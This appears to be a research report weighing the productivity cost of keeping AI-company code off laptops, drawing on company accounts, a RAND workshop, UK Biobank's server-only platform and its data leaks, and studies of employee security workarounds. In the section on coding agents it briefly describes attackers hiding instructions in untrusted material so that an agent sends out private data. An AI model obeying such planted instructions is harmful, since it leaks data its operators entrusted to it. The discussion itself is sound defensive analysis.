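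Discord's engineers work from many places, and some had serious problems even after the company added servers in more regions. Discord lacked good tools to diagnose these problems and built them only after the move. Engineers first worked in containers, which share an operating system, so one person's heavy job could slow down someone else's. In 2023 Discord gave engineers virtual machines, which are more isolated, and adopted new networking software. Requests for help with lag and lost connections then stopped. Much of the trouble therefore seems to have come from the platform's design, though it is hard to tell which change mattered more because Discord made both at once.

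Frontend code, which runs in the user's browser, remained awkward to develop remotely. Every time an engineer saved a change, large files had to cross the network before the result appeared. Many engineers therefore kept frontend code on their laptops and backend code on the server, and had to synchronise the two when a change involved both. They could not do this under remote-only development. AI researchers have a similar problem with plots displayed in the browser.

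The payments company Stripe settled on a similar compromise for its main codebase. In *Stripe's monorepo developer environment*, former Stripe engineer nelhage recalls that for many years people could run code either on their laptops or on servers. By 2019 the company had made servers the default, but source files and editors stayed on laptops, partly because engineers outside the United States faced delays of more than 200 ms and partly so that engineers could keep using whatever editor they liked.

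At Stripe, a program on each laptop copied every saved change to the server that ran the tests. If an engineer started a test before the copying had finished, the server tested the old code, and the engineer might conclude that a correct fix didn't work. Stripe eventually made its test command wait for the copying to finish. Keeping code on laptops therefore causes its own problems when the programs run elsewhere, and remote-only development removes this one.

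Stripe has since moved the files as well. According to Stripe's *Minions*, people at the company now write most of their code in editors connected to a server over SSH, and a new server is ready in 10 seconds. Better remote editors may explain part of the change.

### Why the published accounts lean towards success

A company has little reason to write a blog post about a failed migration. The teams that built these systems also wrote most of the accounts, and Slack's and Stripe's posts both end by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

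Vendors have a more direct interest. On the day it began selling Codespaces to business customers, GitHub (2021) announced that its own engineers had moved to the service. Coder, which supplied Discord's platform, lists three outcomes of that migration, all favourable. The list omits delay and dropped connections, which were Discord's main problem afterwards.

The laptops were often in a poor state already. The programmer Kent Beck recalls that the set-up on his work laptop at the payroll company Gusto broke every few days (Beck, 2022). Almost any well-maintained system would have been an improvement. nelhage credits Stripe's success mainly to a well-staffed team that kept the tools reliable, which grew to about a dozen people, and only secondarily to its technical choices. Some of the improvement that companies attribute to servers may come from assigning a dozen good engineers to fix everyone's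 tools.

Voluntary adoption also makes the average effect look better than it would be under a ban. Suppose 60 per cent of researchers switch because they gain 20 minutes a day, while 40 per cent stay on laptops because they would lose 20 minutes. A survey of those who switched would show a gain of 20 minutes. If the company forced everyone to switch, the average gain would fall to 4 minutes, and the 40 per cent who were worse off would also be the most likely to look for a workaround.

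Despite these biases, the accounts are good evidence that remote editors can work for large numbers of programmers. They are much weaker evidence about pixel streaming, because at Slack, Discord and Stripe the editor normally runs on the laptop. None of the accounts compares how much finished work people produced before and after the move.

### What AI developers have said

AI companies have published less. One of the more specific statements is in an Anthropic job advertisement, *Staff Software Engineer, Developer Productivity (Dev Environments)*. According to the advertisement, AI safety research loses every minute that an engineer or researcher spends waiting for an environment to start, a library to install or an automated test to report a fault. The role's possible projects include getting a new engineer from downloading the code to a running environment in under 60 seconds.

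The advertisement covers both "local and hosted" environments, which suggests that some development at Anthropic still happens on employees' own machines. The waits it lists can occur in either kind of environment, because an environment can also be slow to start on a laptop, and shared automated tests take just as long wherever the researcher wrote the code.

The advertised salary of $405,000 to $485,000 works out to between $220 and $264 an hour over 1,840 working hours a year. Losing 10 minutes a day would add up to about 38 hours a year, or roughly $8,400 to $10,100 of one person's pay. The real loss could be larger if a delayed experiment holds up a whole team. It could also be smaller, because this estimate counts all waiting time as wasted, and people often use short waits to think.

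Another proposed project is a live display of how long engineers wait between editing code and seeing a test result. If the data were split by local and remote work, it would be more useful than anything AI companies have published on the subject, although engineers would still have to choose similar tasks for a fair comparison.

Anthropic also uses remote development environments. In *How AI Agents Are Redefining Developer Workflows at Anthropic* (Potter, 2025), staff member Jacqueline Lee describes building environments on Coder's platform that people can start with one click. The page comes from Coder, so it has the same bias as the vendor's account of Discord, and it contains no timings.

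OpenAI's reported productivity losses came from restrictions on which staff could see what. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times story based on unnamed people close to the company. OpenAI had put projects into "tents", which only approved staff could enter or discuss. It had also blocked internet connections by default on internal systems and kept some systems disconnected from outside networks. Working with other teams became harder and development slowed. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said, though access later became more finely divided.

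A researcher outside the tent lacked access to other people's code, so being able to keep code on a laptop would not have helped. The story is therefore evidence about compartments, which a company can introduce with or without remote-only development. It does suggest that the first version of a strict rule may be cruder than later ones and reduce productivity more.

OpenAI described the costs more directly in August 2026. That summer, a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had involved OpenAI's models, and early tests suggested that Astra, a forthcoming OpenAI model, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

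Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could restart. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra or hacking research were still paused until OpenAI could move them into stricter environments. Separately, the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI presented the measures as part of a wider tightening, not simply a response to the breach.

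All of this happened on servers. The new rules isolate code that models write and limit what a compromised program can reach, and a paused experiment stays paused whether or not the researcher's code is on a laptop. The lesson for remote-only development is that the transition can interrupt work. A company that bans local code has to move every small analysis that people used to run on their laptops to its servers, and some of that work may stop for days or weeks if the ban takes effect before the servers are ready for it. Laptop analyses are much simpler to move than large training runs, so the interruption should be shorter than OpenAI's.

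These statements show that AI companies place a high value on research time, and that at least one accepted losing a good deal of it for the sake of security. None of them measures how much keeping code off laptops reduces productivity.

### What RAND's experts disagreed about

RAND's workshop in May 2025 came closest to a debate among specialists about whether such losses are worthwhile. Ten experts met for two days in San Francisco, and another ten contributed in writing. They rated how feasible each kind of attack was and how well each security measure would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the gap between the two ratings to decide where their proposed security levels were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

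The experts largely agreed about the basic measures at the two lowest security levels, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to impose little burden. Measures that would seriously affect productivity, collaboration or company culture were highly controversial. But those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its burdens generally agreed that the threat was real and the burdens were heavy. They disagreed about whether the protection justified those burdens for a given company.

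Experts can agree on how much a security rule slows research and how much harm a theft would do, yet disagree about whether to adopt the rule. Suppose it slows a company's research by 2 per cent, or about seven days of progress a year, and a theft would shorten the company's lead over a competitor by eight months. The rule is then worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of such a theft by more than about 3 percentage points. An expert who expects a reduction of 5 points will support it, while one who expects 1 point will oppose it. If the slowdown is 6 per cent, neither should support it.

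The workshop provided no figure for the slowdown. Participants rated attacks and defences, and most of them were security specialists. Four were listed under security engineering, four under security leadership, three under spying through human contacts, three under hardware security and one under AI research. Security specialists know how much effort a control takes to run and how much staff complain about it, but few of them spend their days monitoring training runs.

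The experts' backgrounds also influenced some of their judgements. Several from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that costly physical measures, such as soundproofing rooms or shielding them against radio signals, were necessary. Most of those from intelligence considered these measures essential for defending against states.

Most of the controversial measures were also harsher than a ban on local code. Those at the top two levels include travel restrictions and sealed facilities, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to change how a company operates. They describe the constraints at level 3 only as noticeable. The experts' agreement that strong security is burdensome therefore doesn't show that they think remote-only development is.

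### How coding agents change the costs

These judgements, and most of the company accounts, assume that people write the code. In Claude in the Cloud (June 2026), a developer who had worked at CodeSandbox, which offered development environments on its own servers, argues that such environments never caught on because they moved the writing of code to the cloud. According to the post, writing code is personal and needs quick responses, but neither matters for a coding agent.

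The claim that cloud environments didn't catch on fits the wider market better than it fits large companies. Few of the developers in Balić's survey regularly used a cloud editor, whereas nearly all the engineers in Slack's project switched to servers. The developer attributes the difference to set-up, which is complicated at big companies anyway but hardly needed for most projects. The post also introduces a guide to running Anthropic's Claude on servers, so its author has an interest in the argument. Still, the post is a useful counterweight to the success stories because its author used to build cloud environments.

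An engineer's connection matters little once they have handed a task to one of Stripe's agents, called minions. Stripe explains that an engineer usually starts a minion by mentioning it in a chat thread. The minion gets a fresh server of the same kind that people use, reads the thread and any linked documents, edits the code and runs quick checks. It then has at most two attempts at the full automated tests before it hands the work back. The engineer's laptop only sends one message at the start and loads the result at the end. Each week, Stripe merges more than 1,300 changes that contain no human-written code, though people review them all.

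Engineers still take part in most AI-assisted work at Stripe. In its *Developer keynote*, Stripe says that its coding agents, called minions, ship over 1,000 changes a week, or about 4,400 in a 31-day month. In March, its engineers also created over 57,000 changes with AI coding assistants, roughly 13 for every change an agent made alone. This ratio is inexact because it compares changes created with changes shipped, but delay evidently still affects a lot of work in which an engineer goes back and forth with an assistant.

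Agents on the company's servers reduce some costs of remote-only development and leave others much as they were.

| Cost | Effect of agents on the server |
|---|---|
| Delay in typing and pointing | Falls, because the researcher types a request instead of the code |
| Dropped sessions | Falls for tasks already under way, but questions and finished work wait for the researcher |
| Reviewing code | Remains, and total reviewing time may grow as agents produce more |
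| Exploring plots | Remains where each answer determines the next question |
| Access and approvals | Remains, and may grow because agents need permissions too |
| Platform outages | Remains, and each one may stop several tasks at once |

A ban on local code takes less away from researchers if they would send much of their work to servers anyway, and agents give them reasons to do so. Potter quotes Cat Wu, the product manager for Anthropic's coding agent, as saying that people commonly run two to four agents at once, and that agents on a server keep working after the laptop is closed. At Stripe, an engineer may have half a dozen servers running. Running several agents on a laptop is harder because they compete for memory and can interfere with each other's files. Uber has also adapted its remote environments for agents, according to a conference talk reported by AI Engineer (2026).

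Most of the time spent reviewing an agent's work goes to reading, which is no slower on a server. Suppose a researcher checks six changes a day with ten files each, on a server in Dublin with a 116 ms round trip. With a remote editor, opening the 60 files adds about 7 seconds if each needs one round trip. With pixel streaming, every scroll is delayed too. At 20 scrolls per file, the 1,200 delays add only about 2 minutes and 20 seconds, but each is a small irritation.

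Plotting may come to account for a larger share of the lost productivity. If an agent writes the training script, the researcher has more time to interpret the results, which can involve the linked plots that latency affected most in Liu and Heer's experiment.

Productivity losses from access restrictions are the hardest to predict. Potter reports Lee's advice that an agent's environment should never combine private data, internet access and untrusted material, because an attacker could hide instructions in the material that make the agent send the data out. An agent that works on secret training code already has access to private data. Letting it search the web would add the other two, so a researcher who wants it to try a method from a new public paper may first have to get the paper and its code approved. The advice also applies to laptops, but a company can enforce it far more easily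 on its own servers.

Agents can also undermine the compartments that slowed people down at OpenAI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might reveal a secret project to someone who isn't allowed to see it. A company can prevent this by limiting what each agent can read, but an agent with too little access may produce code that doesn't fit the rest of the system. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also rule out AI code assistants that don't run locally. An AI company could run its own model inside the protected environment, but researchers would lose any outside assistant they prefer. If the approved agent is much worse, they have a new reason to keep code on a laptop, where an unapproved agent can read it.

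## UK Biobank's move to a server-only platform

In 2024 UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, stopped letting most researchers download that data. This is the closest large example of computational researchers losing their local copies. Security was one of the main reasons for the change, unlike at Slack or Uber. The rule covers only the data, but code that analyses the data has to run where the data is.

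From 2012, approved researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data to their own computers. UK Biobank first de-identified the data by removing names, addresses and other direct identifiers and giving each volunteer a code number. Each institution signed a contract to keep the data secure, not share it, and delete it when the project ended, usually after three years. More than 4,000 projects had received data this way by mid-2024, according to an investigation by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee published in June 2026 (UK Biobank, 2026).

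### How the platform replaced downloads

Sequencing every volunteer's DNA produced petabytes of data, and storing a copy would have cost millions of pounds a year, according to UK Biobank's account of its security. In 2021 the charity therefore launched the Research Analysis Platform (UKB-RAP), a set of cloud servers where researchers could analyse the genomes but not download them. They could still download almost all of UK Biobank's other data.

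On 5 July 2024, UK Biobank announced that it would release new data only on the platform. The charity said that its data was growing quickly and that it wanted more control over confidential information than it could have over downloaded copies. About a third of active projects already worked only on the platform. Roughly 3,000 projects held downloaded data, which they could keep until the projects ended.

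Health researchers call a server-only platform a trusted research environment. Outside researchers can analyse sensitive data on its controlled servers but may not download it. UK Biobank's version lacked an output check, or airlock, in which people or software review each file before it leaves the platform.

### What researchers objected to

Most of the published objections were about money. Many universities run their own computing clusters, which a research group with a downloaded copy of the data can use at little cost to itself, but on the platform the group pays for its computing. Timothy Raben, a statistical geneticist at Michigan State University, told The Transmitter (2024), a neuroscience news site, that many groups would give up this kind of research because of the cost. Raben estimated that running every analysis on the platform would double annual research expenses.

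Imaging researchers expected the move to hurt their work most. They often adjust an analysis and rerun it several times. The neuroscientist Elvisha Dhamala said this was no problem on a local network but would be "extremely prohibitive" on a commercial cloud. Franco Pestilli, also a neuroscientist, thought the platform might be workable for some other researchers, such as those studying how lifestyle affects ageing.

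UK Biobank already gave early-career researchers and those in poorer countries credits for computing and storage, in units of £1,000. It now offered these credits to anyone who needed support. Rory Collins, the chief executive, called the move to a server-only platform "painful" but said it would keep the resource stable in the long term and the data available to researchers. He also hoped it would help UK Biobank obtain records from family doctors.

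These objections were predictions made in the weeks after the announcement, not measurements of lost work. They also concern a different loss from the one researchers at an AI company would face. The UK Biobank researchers were giving up university clusters as well as laptops, and part of the extra expense was a bill that moved from the university to the research group. An AI company pays for its servers either way, but charging its teams for each run could have a similar effect. If every plot or test uses some of a team's small GPU budget, researchers may try fewer variations, however fast the servers are.

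Imaging researchers outside Britain objected that the platform lacked software for analysing images, and UK Biobank responded by creating exemptions. According to UK Biobank's *Applying for a data access exemption*, researchers could ask to download particular data if the platform lacked the software they needed, cost too much or had too few GPUs. The committee that reviewed requests met only four times a year and never allowed downloads of whole genomes. By mid-2026, about 200 institutions had valid exemptions that let them keep local copies of data.

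### Volunteers' data in public code

Data continued to appear on public websites after the change. The Guardian investigated this in a March 2026 article, which the website Lead Pakistan reposted as *Confidential health records from UK BioBank project exposed online*. Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices to remove data. Some files held only ID numbers, or test results for a few people. The largest problem was a dataset with millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 volunteers, which Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* also reported.

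Luc Rocher of the University of Oxford gave a higher count in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, saying that data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year. Both figures could be correct, because they cover different periods and some researchers remove files without a legal notice. Rocher added that two facts about a person can be enough to find them in the leaked data, so removing names offers limited protection.

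UK Biobank describes these leaks as accidents. They can happen when researchers publish the code behind their results, as journals and funders increasingly want them to. A researcher who uploads a whole project folder also uploads any data table inside it. Even when the folder contains no tables, a notebook can expose data because it saves the code's displayed output. Deleting the file afterwards doesn't remove the data from the repository, since Git keeps earlier versions.

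The Oversight Committee expected the accidents to stop once researchers had no local data to upload, which seems too optimistic. UK Biobank's own *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* warns that scripts written for the platform can carry data into public code. A researcher has to take a notebook off the platform to publish it, and its saved output may still contain 20 rows of medical records. Keeping the data on a server prevents this only if someone also checks the code that leaves the platform.

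Since 30 April 2026, researchers have had to run a checking program on their files before posting code on GitHub. UK Biobank also searches GitHub, Hugging Face and similar sites every day. Its software first looks for patterns such as volunteers' ID numbers, and AI agents then read the suspicious projects to judge whether they expose real data. The daily search catches a leak only after the data has become public, when somebody may already have copied it.

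### How data left the platform

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering volunteers' data for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods and services in China. UK Biobank reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers. Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, told MPs that at least one of the three datasets seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

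The investigators linked the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the hospital's lead researcher said that someone outside the project, a postgraduate researcher in one case and a temporary employee in the other, had used a registered colleague's account. The remaining case is less clear, because the listing showed ID numbers from one hospital's project but offered a dataset from another project. The Oversight Committee relied heavily on the hospitals' statements and had little opportunity to verify them.

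By the end of August 2024, UK Biobank had marked all of its own data files as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download files they had created on the platform, because they needed to take out their results. The platform did not check whether those files contained individual records. Someone could, for example, open a protected table, remove a column, save the rest as a new file and download it. The committee believes that the people behind the listings modified the data and then exported it.

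UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* forbade this, as it bans downloads of any data about individuals, including variables that researchers have calculated on the platform. UK Biobank relied on training and contracts to enforce that part of the ban. Its platform provider looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened, and UK Biobank's own monitoring had not found the listings.

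Before the sale listings, in April 2025, the privacy campaign group medConfidential (2025) quoted a letter in which platform users warned that a malicious user "could trivially export data from RAP in several different ways" and said that UK Biobank's access team had confirmed this. After the listings, medConfidential (2026) accused UK Biobank of replacing one download service with another. The criticism is largely fair for ordinary tables, but whole genomes were better protected, if only because so much data is hard to move.

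An AI company could make the same mistake by blocking downloads from its code repository but letting researchers take out anything they label as results. A researcher could paste a training script into a text file, label it as results, and download it. UK Biobank's users needed a way to publish their findings, but most people who read an AI company's results also work on its servers, so the company can block many more downloads without stopping useful work.

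### Deleting old copies and checking new files

The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations. The most relevant are that UK Biobank stop all downloads of individual records from the platform, remove old copies from researchers' computers and audit the deletions. The committee also recommended a dedicated security team and a full review of how researchers get access. Its other recommendations included telling the board and volunteers about an incident sooner.

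Two years after the announcement, many copies remained outside the platform. The groups in this table may overlap.

| Who held or may still hold data | Approximate number | What the rules required |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions allowed to download before August 2024 | 1,500 | Delete when the project ends |
| Institutions that had not confirmed deletion after their contracts ended | 700 | Delete and confirm |
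| Institutions with exemptions from the 2024 rule | 200 | Delete when the exemption ends, typically at the end of 2026 |
| Unfinished projects with older downloads, April 2026 | 1,200 | Delete by April 2027 at the latest |

An AI company should find it easier to delete local files, because it can wipe the laptops it manages. UK Biobank has to ask hundreds of independent institutions to delete theirs and then trust or audit their answers.

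Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking their new files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff, or one for every 60 or so users. It had therefore already planned an automated check when the sale listings appeared. In its February 2026 tender for the system, UK Biobank noted that trusted research environments had so far relied on people to check files.

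The planned system will have a holding area for files that researchers want to download and AI software that approves or blocks their release. Under the committee's detailed schedule, the holding area would be ready in October or November 2026 and the software between April and June 2027. Other UK Biobank statements give dates from the end of 2026 to early 2027 for the software, so the timetable is uncertain.

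In May 2026, UK Biobank stopped accepting requests for exemptions, which had been the approved way to get a local copy of the data, and it had not resumed by 1 July, according to its *Will we still be able to request an exemption to download data?* (2026). A researcher whose software didn't run on the platform could ask for technical help but could no longer apply to work elsewhere.

### Six months without the platform

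UK Biobank suspended the whole platform on 23 April 2026, at the government's request. It ended all running analyses and told 28,582 researchers by email to expect access again in early May. Around the start of November, the platform was still closed to more than 20,000 researchers, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*.

A closure from 23 April to 1 November covers about 970 of the 1,840 working hours in a year. That is over 100 times the nine hours a year that a researcher would lose if five services each worked 99.9 per cent of the time. Few researchers would have spent all those hours on UK Biobank data, and many could turn to other projects. Even so, a single security decision blocked far more access than ordinary outages usually do. UK Biobank told users that an outage at Amazon Web Services had also disrupted the platform,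 but the service recovered.

Researchers complained of missed or threatened thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funding milestones. By 7 May, UK Biobank had received only 97 support requests about the incident, but that count is a poor measure of the harm because the support team couldn't reopen the platform. Collins, in *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, promised not to charge for storage during the closure or for the interrupted jobs. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, later extended every project and its computing credits by six months, though this may not help doctoral students whose own funding isn't extended.

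The suspension applied to the platform, so projects with permission to keep older downloads could in principle continue. Researchers who had moved all their work to the platform were the most exposed. Such an experience gives even people who find the servers fast and convenient a reason to keep a private copy. One long shutdown at an AI company could create the same incentive. For security staff, though, the ability to cut off every user at once is a strong argument for a server-only system. UK Biobank could not do this with the copies it had already handed out.

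Collins planned for researchers to return in stages. At first they would not be able to download results, and later downloads would be checked manually, with limited capacity. Institutions must also confirm that they have deleted data from finished projects. The new controls include two-factor authentication and a time-out after 15 minutes of inactivity, which could interrupt someone who stops to read a paper. By December, reopening was under way, and the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a session on 16 December about what they may take off the platform.

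### Whether inconvenience caused the leaks

After UK Biobank took away local copies, researchers found the platform expensive and awkward, and data then leaked. There is only weak evidence that the platform's cost and awkwardness caused the leaks.

Thousands of projects still had permission to hold older downloads, so a researcher could upload data by accident without having broken the download rule. Pressure to publish code was also growing. The 80 takedown notices were UK Biobank's responses to leaks it found, and the charity would send more notices if it searched harder. Without comparable figures from before July 2024, it isn't possible to tell from the notices whether the new rule made leaks more or less common.

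The sale listings were deliberate, but they don't look like attempts to get research done. The people involved offered the data to strangers, and the Oversight Committee doesn't know what motivated them. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, where the postgraduate researcher had exported data, the project already held an approved local copy from earlier years, so the team had no obvious need to bypass the platform to work locally.

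The shared accounts are closer to a workaround, because lending a password avoids the background checks and training that registering a new researcher involves. But nobody has reported whether the registered researchers lent their passwords to save time or for some other reason, or whether they even knew their accounts were being used. The borrowers' later exports don't show why they had the passwords.

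UK Biobank is better placed than outsiders to test this explanation. Its analysts traced a screenshot of ID numbers to a particular project, so they could probably do the same for many of the files on GitHub. If most came from projects with permission to hold local copies, inconvenience would explain little. If many came from projects that had only ever used the platform, researchers must have taken data out against the rules, although some could have done so by accident in a notebook. UK Biobank would still need to interview researchers to find out why they took the data out.

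The records could also miss the most important workarounds. A researcher who exports a table, analyses it on a university cluster and tells nobody won't appear in a takedown notice or a sale listing. UK Biobank has begun to review the platform's logs back to mid-2024, which might reveal such exports, though it warns that the logs may be incomplete. The case therefore doesn't show whether inconvenience caused the leaks or whether researchers worked around the platform.

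### Evidence from other trusted research environments

Other trusted research environments have had difficulties similar to UK Biobank's. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 22 people who ran such environments, mostly in Britain. The environments worked well for standard statistics on tables but were weaker at handling very large datasets, supporting software and AI development, and moving files in and out quickly. Much the same gaps led UK Biobank to grant exemptions to imaging researchers, and they affect the kind of work that AI researchers do most.

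The operators found AI models especially hard to check. Someone can hide personal records in a model's weights, and a model can also memorise some of its training data without anyone intending it. Five of the 22 operators allowed researchers to export AI models, and eight prohibited it. Fourteen of 19 environments let researchers export source code, although a script can contain data too.

The operators described manual file checks as slow and prone to error, but none thought that software could replace the people doing them. Their scepticism dates from 2022, before AI systems could read whole code projects, as UK Biobank's now do. It is not yet clear whether such a system can stop disguised data without delaying thousands of legitimate results.

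None of the environments had suffered a breach serious enough to report to the authorities. Two operators mentioned lapses, such as a researcher asking to export data that the rules didn't allow. An output check can stop such a mistake from becoming a leak. But Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed only the operators, who may never learn about a researcher's successful workaround.

Rho and Park (2023), in *An Investigation of Factors Influencing the Postponement of the Use*, surveyed 131 potential users in South Korean hospitals and universities about distributed research networks, which let researchers analyse medical data from several institutions without receiving the data itself. People who expected more work, or doubted that the networks would be useful for their research, were more inclined to put off using them. Worries about privacy, responsibility and cost had no clear effect once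 Rho and Park took the other concerns into account.

Only 15 of the respondents had ever used such a network, so the survey mostly measured expectations. Those 15 were less inclined to postpone, with an average score of 2.7 compared with 3.7 for everyone else. Experience may have reassured them, or they may have tried it because they already liked the idea.

The survey also suggests that researchers may avoid the system altogether instead of looking for workarounds. Raben expected many groups to give up this kind of research, and a medical researcher may be able to choose a different dataset. An AI company's researchers can't easily avoid their employer's servers, but they may be able to choose projects that need less of the protected code or data. The company could lose useful research this way without any sign of a problem in its security logs.

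## Field studies of why people work around security rules

Security logs can show that someone broke a rule, but they rarely show why. To find out, researchers have interviewed employees, surveyed them daily and observed them at work. They have found many workarounds, which are unapproved ways of getting work done that avoid a security control. Most of the people who used them were trying to do their jobs, and many blamed rules that slowed them down. But inconvenience only moderately predicts who will follow a rule.

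### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the burden of complying against the benefits to themselves and their employer. The researchers concluded that people comply less with security rules beyond a certain limit, which the paper calls the compliance budget. They advised companies to use this budget on the rules that matter most.

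All of a person's security tasks draw on the same budget. In the slides for *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse explains that the burden accumulates across tasks, and that the burden people perceive matters more than the burden that could be measured. Suppose a researcher will put up with 20 minutes of security chores a day. Logging in takes 12 minutes and requests for access take 5, which leaves 3. If remote plotting then adds 5 minutes of waiting, the researcher may start keeping data on the laptop and blame the plots, although the company could have prevented this by making logins faster. Measuring the budget in minutes is a simplification, because a stuttering screen can annoy people without taking much of their time.

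Some people who run out of patience with a security rule follow it but give up the work it makes difficult. Sasse also lists employees who stopped taking a company laptop with them, stopped answering email from home, avoided working with outside organisations or left their jobs. If a researcher gives up coding on trains, the code stays safe, but the company loses the work they would have done there.

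Seventeen interviews are enough to learn what people consider when deciding whether to follow a security rule, but not to show that compliance drops at a particular point. To test that, a company would have to add security tasks one at a time and record when people began to skip them. The compliance budget is therefore a plausible explanation, but it can't be used to predict how much delay would lead an AI researcher to make a private copy.

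### Shadow security

Some employees replace a rule they find unworkable with a precaution of their own. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) call this "shadow security" in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, which analyses interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company in Britain and the United States. Interviewers spent about 50 minutes with each employee and asked about their experience of security policies, but did not encourage them to admit breaking any.

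All 118 participants knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 described steps they took to protect it. Even so, 47 said that following the rules slowed their work. Security controls had blocked a task for 53 of them, and 43 described using unapproved methods when this happened.

Twelve participants kept local versions of files they were working on, which remote-only development forbids, because of problems with the company's VPN. One explained that "the network is slow, response times can be really bad", so staff moved large files to their laptops and put them back at the end of the day. Thirteen mentioned using a colleague's login because getting their own access took too long. A new member of one team waited about four months for access.

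The employees' own precautions were often weaker than they believed. One participant, who had no encrypted memory stick, moved files on an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards, which gave no protection if the stick was lost on the way. Similarly, an AI researcher might copy a training script to a laptop on Monday and delete it on Friday, but a hacker who already had access to the laptop could take it on Tuesday.

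Teams also developed their own versions of the rules. Fifty-seven participants said they interpreted security messages by talking to their manager or colleagues, but none of the three managers interviewed had received security training. At an AI company, one team leader might treat making a local copy as a serious breach, while another considers it normal to make one before a flight.

Kirlappos and colleagues warn that strict technical controls may prevent workarounds but leave employees resentful. For example, when pixel streaming is used and file transfer is blocked, a researcher with a bad connection can't easily copy the code out and may become angrier instead.

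The 12 people with local copies were about 10 per cent of the sample, but that isn't a reliable estimate for the company, let alone for AI researchers. The participants had answered an invitation in the company newsletter, which the head of information security supported, so they may have cared about security more than most employees. Others may have kept local copies without mentioning them. A doctoral thesis with the same main title, by Kirlappos (2016), widened the research to 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses from two large organisations, but it also relied on what employees chose to report.

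### Workarounds in hospitals

For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed or observed hundreds of medical workers, shadowed clinicians and spoke to 19 security and IT specialists. They found passwords on sticky notes in many hospitals. Entire units shared a single password for a medical device and kept it taped to the device.

Many workarounds were responses to automatic logouts. One physician used a dictation system that logged users out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. The physician estimated that logging in took almost 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day, which would mean about 90 logins, or one every nine minutes. At another hospital, the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to prevent logouts. RAND's benchmark for SL2 can require staff to confirm their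 identity more often than every nine minutes, but touching a hardware key takes a few seconds at most.

Nurses also kept private records, writing each patient's tasks on a single sheet of paper they called the "nurse's brain". One said that people would be lost without it. The sheet sometimes held information that nurses didn't want in the official record. A researcher could find a private folder of plots and half-finished scripts just as useful and as hard to give up.

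Koppel and colleagues conclude that workarounds are normal in hospitals and that staff often teach them as correct practice. Their direct observations show that staff actually use workarounds and don't just talk about them. But they didn't count how many workers followed each rule, and they took some examples from discussion lists and other publications. Clinicians may also have a better reason to break a rule than AI researchers do, because a delay can harm a patient. The study is therefore good evidence of how workarounds spread through a workplace, but a weak basis for estimating how many researchers would use them.

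### A daily survey of remote workers

For *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress* (2022), Posey and Shoss asked more than 330 people who worked from home to report their stress and rule-breaking on each of ten working days. Sixty-seven per cent broke a security policy at least once, and on average people failed to comply in one of every 20 tasks.

The three most common reasons for knowingly breaking a rule were "to better accomplish tasks for my job", to get something the person needed and to help colleagues with their work. Together they accounted for 85 per cent of cases, and only 3 per cent involved a wish to cause harm. The first two reasons are broad enough to include a slow connection, a missing permission or an urgent deadline, so the answers don't show how often inconvenience was the cause.

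The figures also suggest that some people broke rules much more often than others. If everyone had done five tasks a day, with the same independent 5 per cent chance of breaking a rule on each, about 92 per cent would have broken at least one in ten days, but only 67 per cent did. If the same is true of AI researchers, a few people may account for most private copies, and a company-wide average would not show this.

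People were more likely to break rules knowingly on days when they felt more stressed. In *Employees as a Source of Security Issues in Times of Change*, Posey and Shoss (2023) analysed the daily answers of 333 people in more detail. When security made more competing demands on someone than usual, that person later broke more rules. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different people, because a person's general carelessness stays much the same from day to day. However, a deadline could explain both changes by making security feel more demanding and pushing people to break rules.

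The survey covered people in many industries who worked from home during the pandemic. It relied on their own reports, so it couldn't count violations they didn't know they had committed.

Broader surveys are less informative. Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets* reports that the security company CyberArk surveyed over 14,000 employees in six countries and found that a majority may sidestep security policies to be more productive. CyberArk sells protection against such behaviour. A figure for all security policies also combines minor lapses, such as reusing a password, with serious ones, such as copying secret code.

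### How inconvenience compares with other causes

*Seeing the forest and the trees*, a 2017 analysis by Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, combined the results of 25 studies of compliance with security policies. The table shows how strongly some factors were related to compliance. Zero means no relationship, and a negative number means people comply less as the factor increases. General policies cover security as a whole, while specific ones cover a single matter such as virus scanning or backups.

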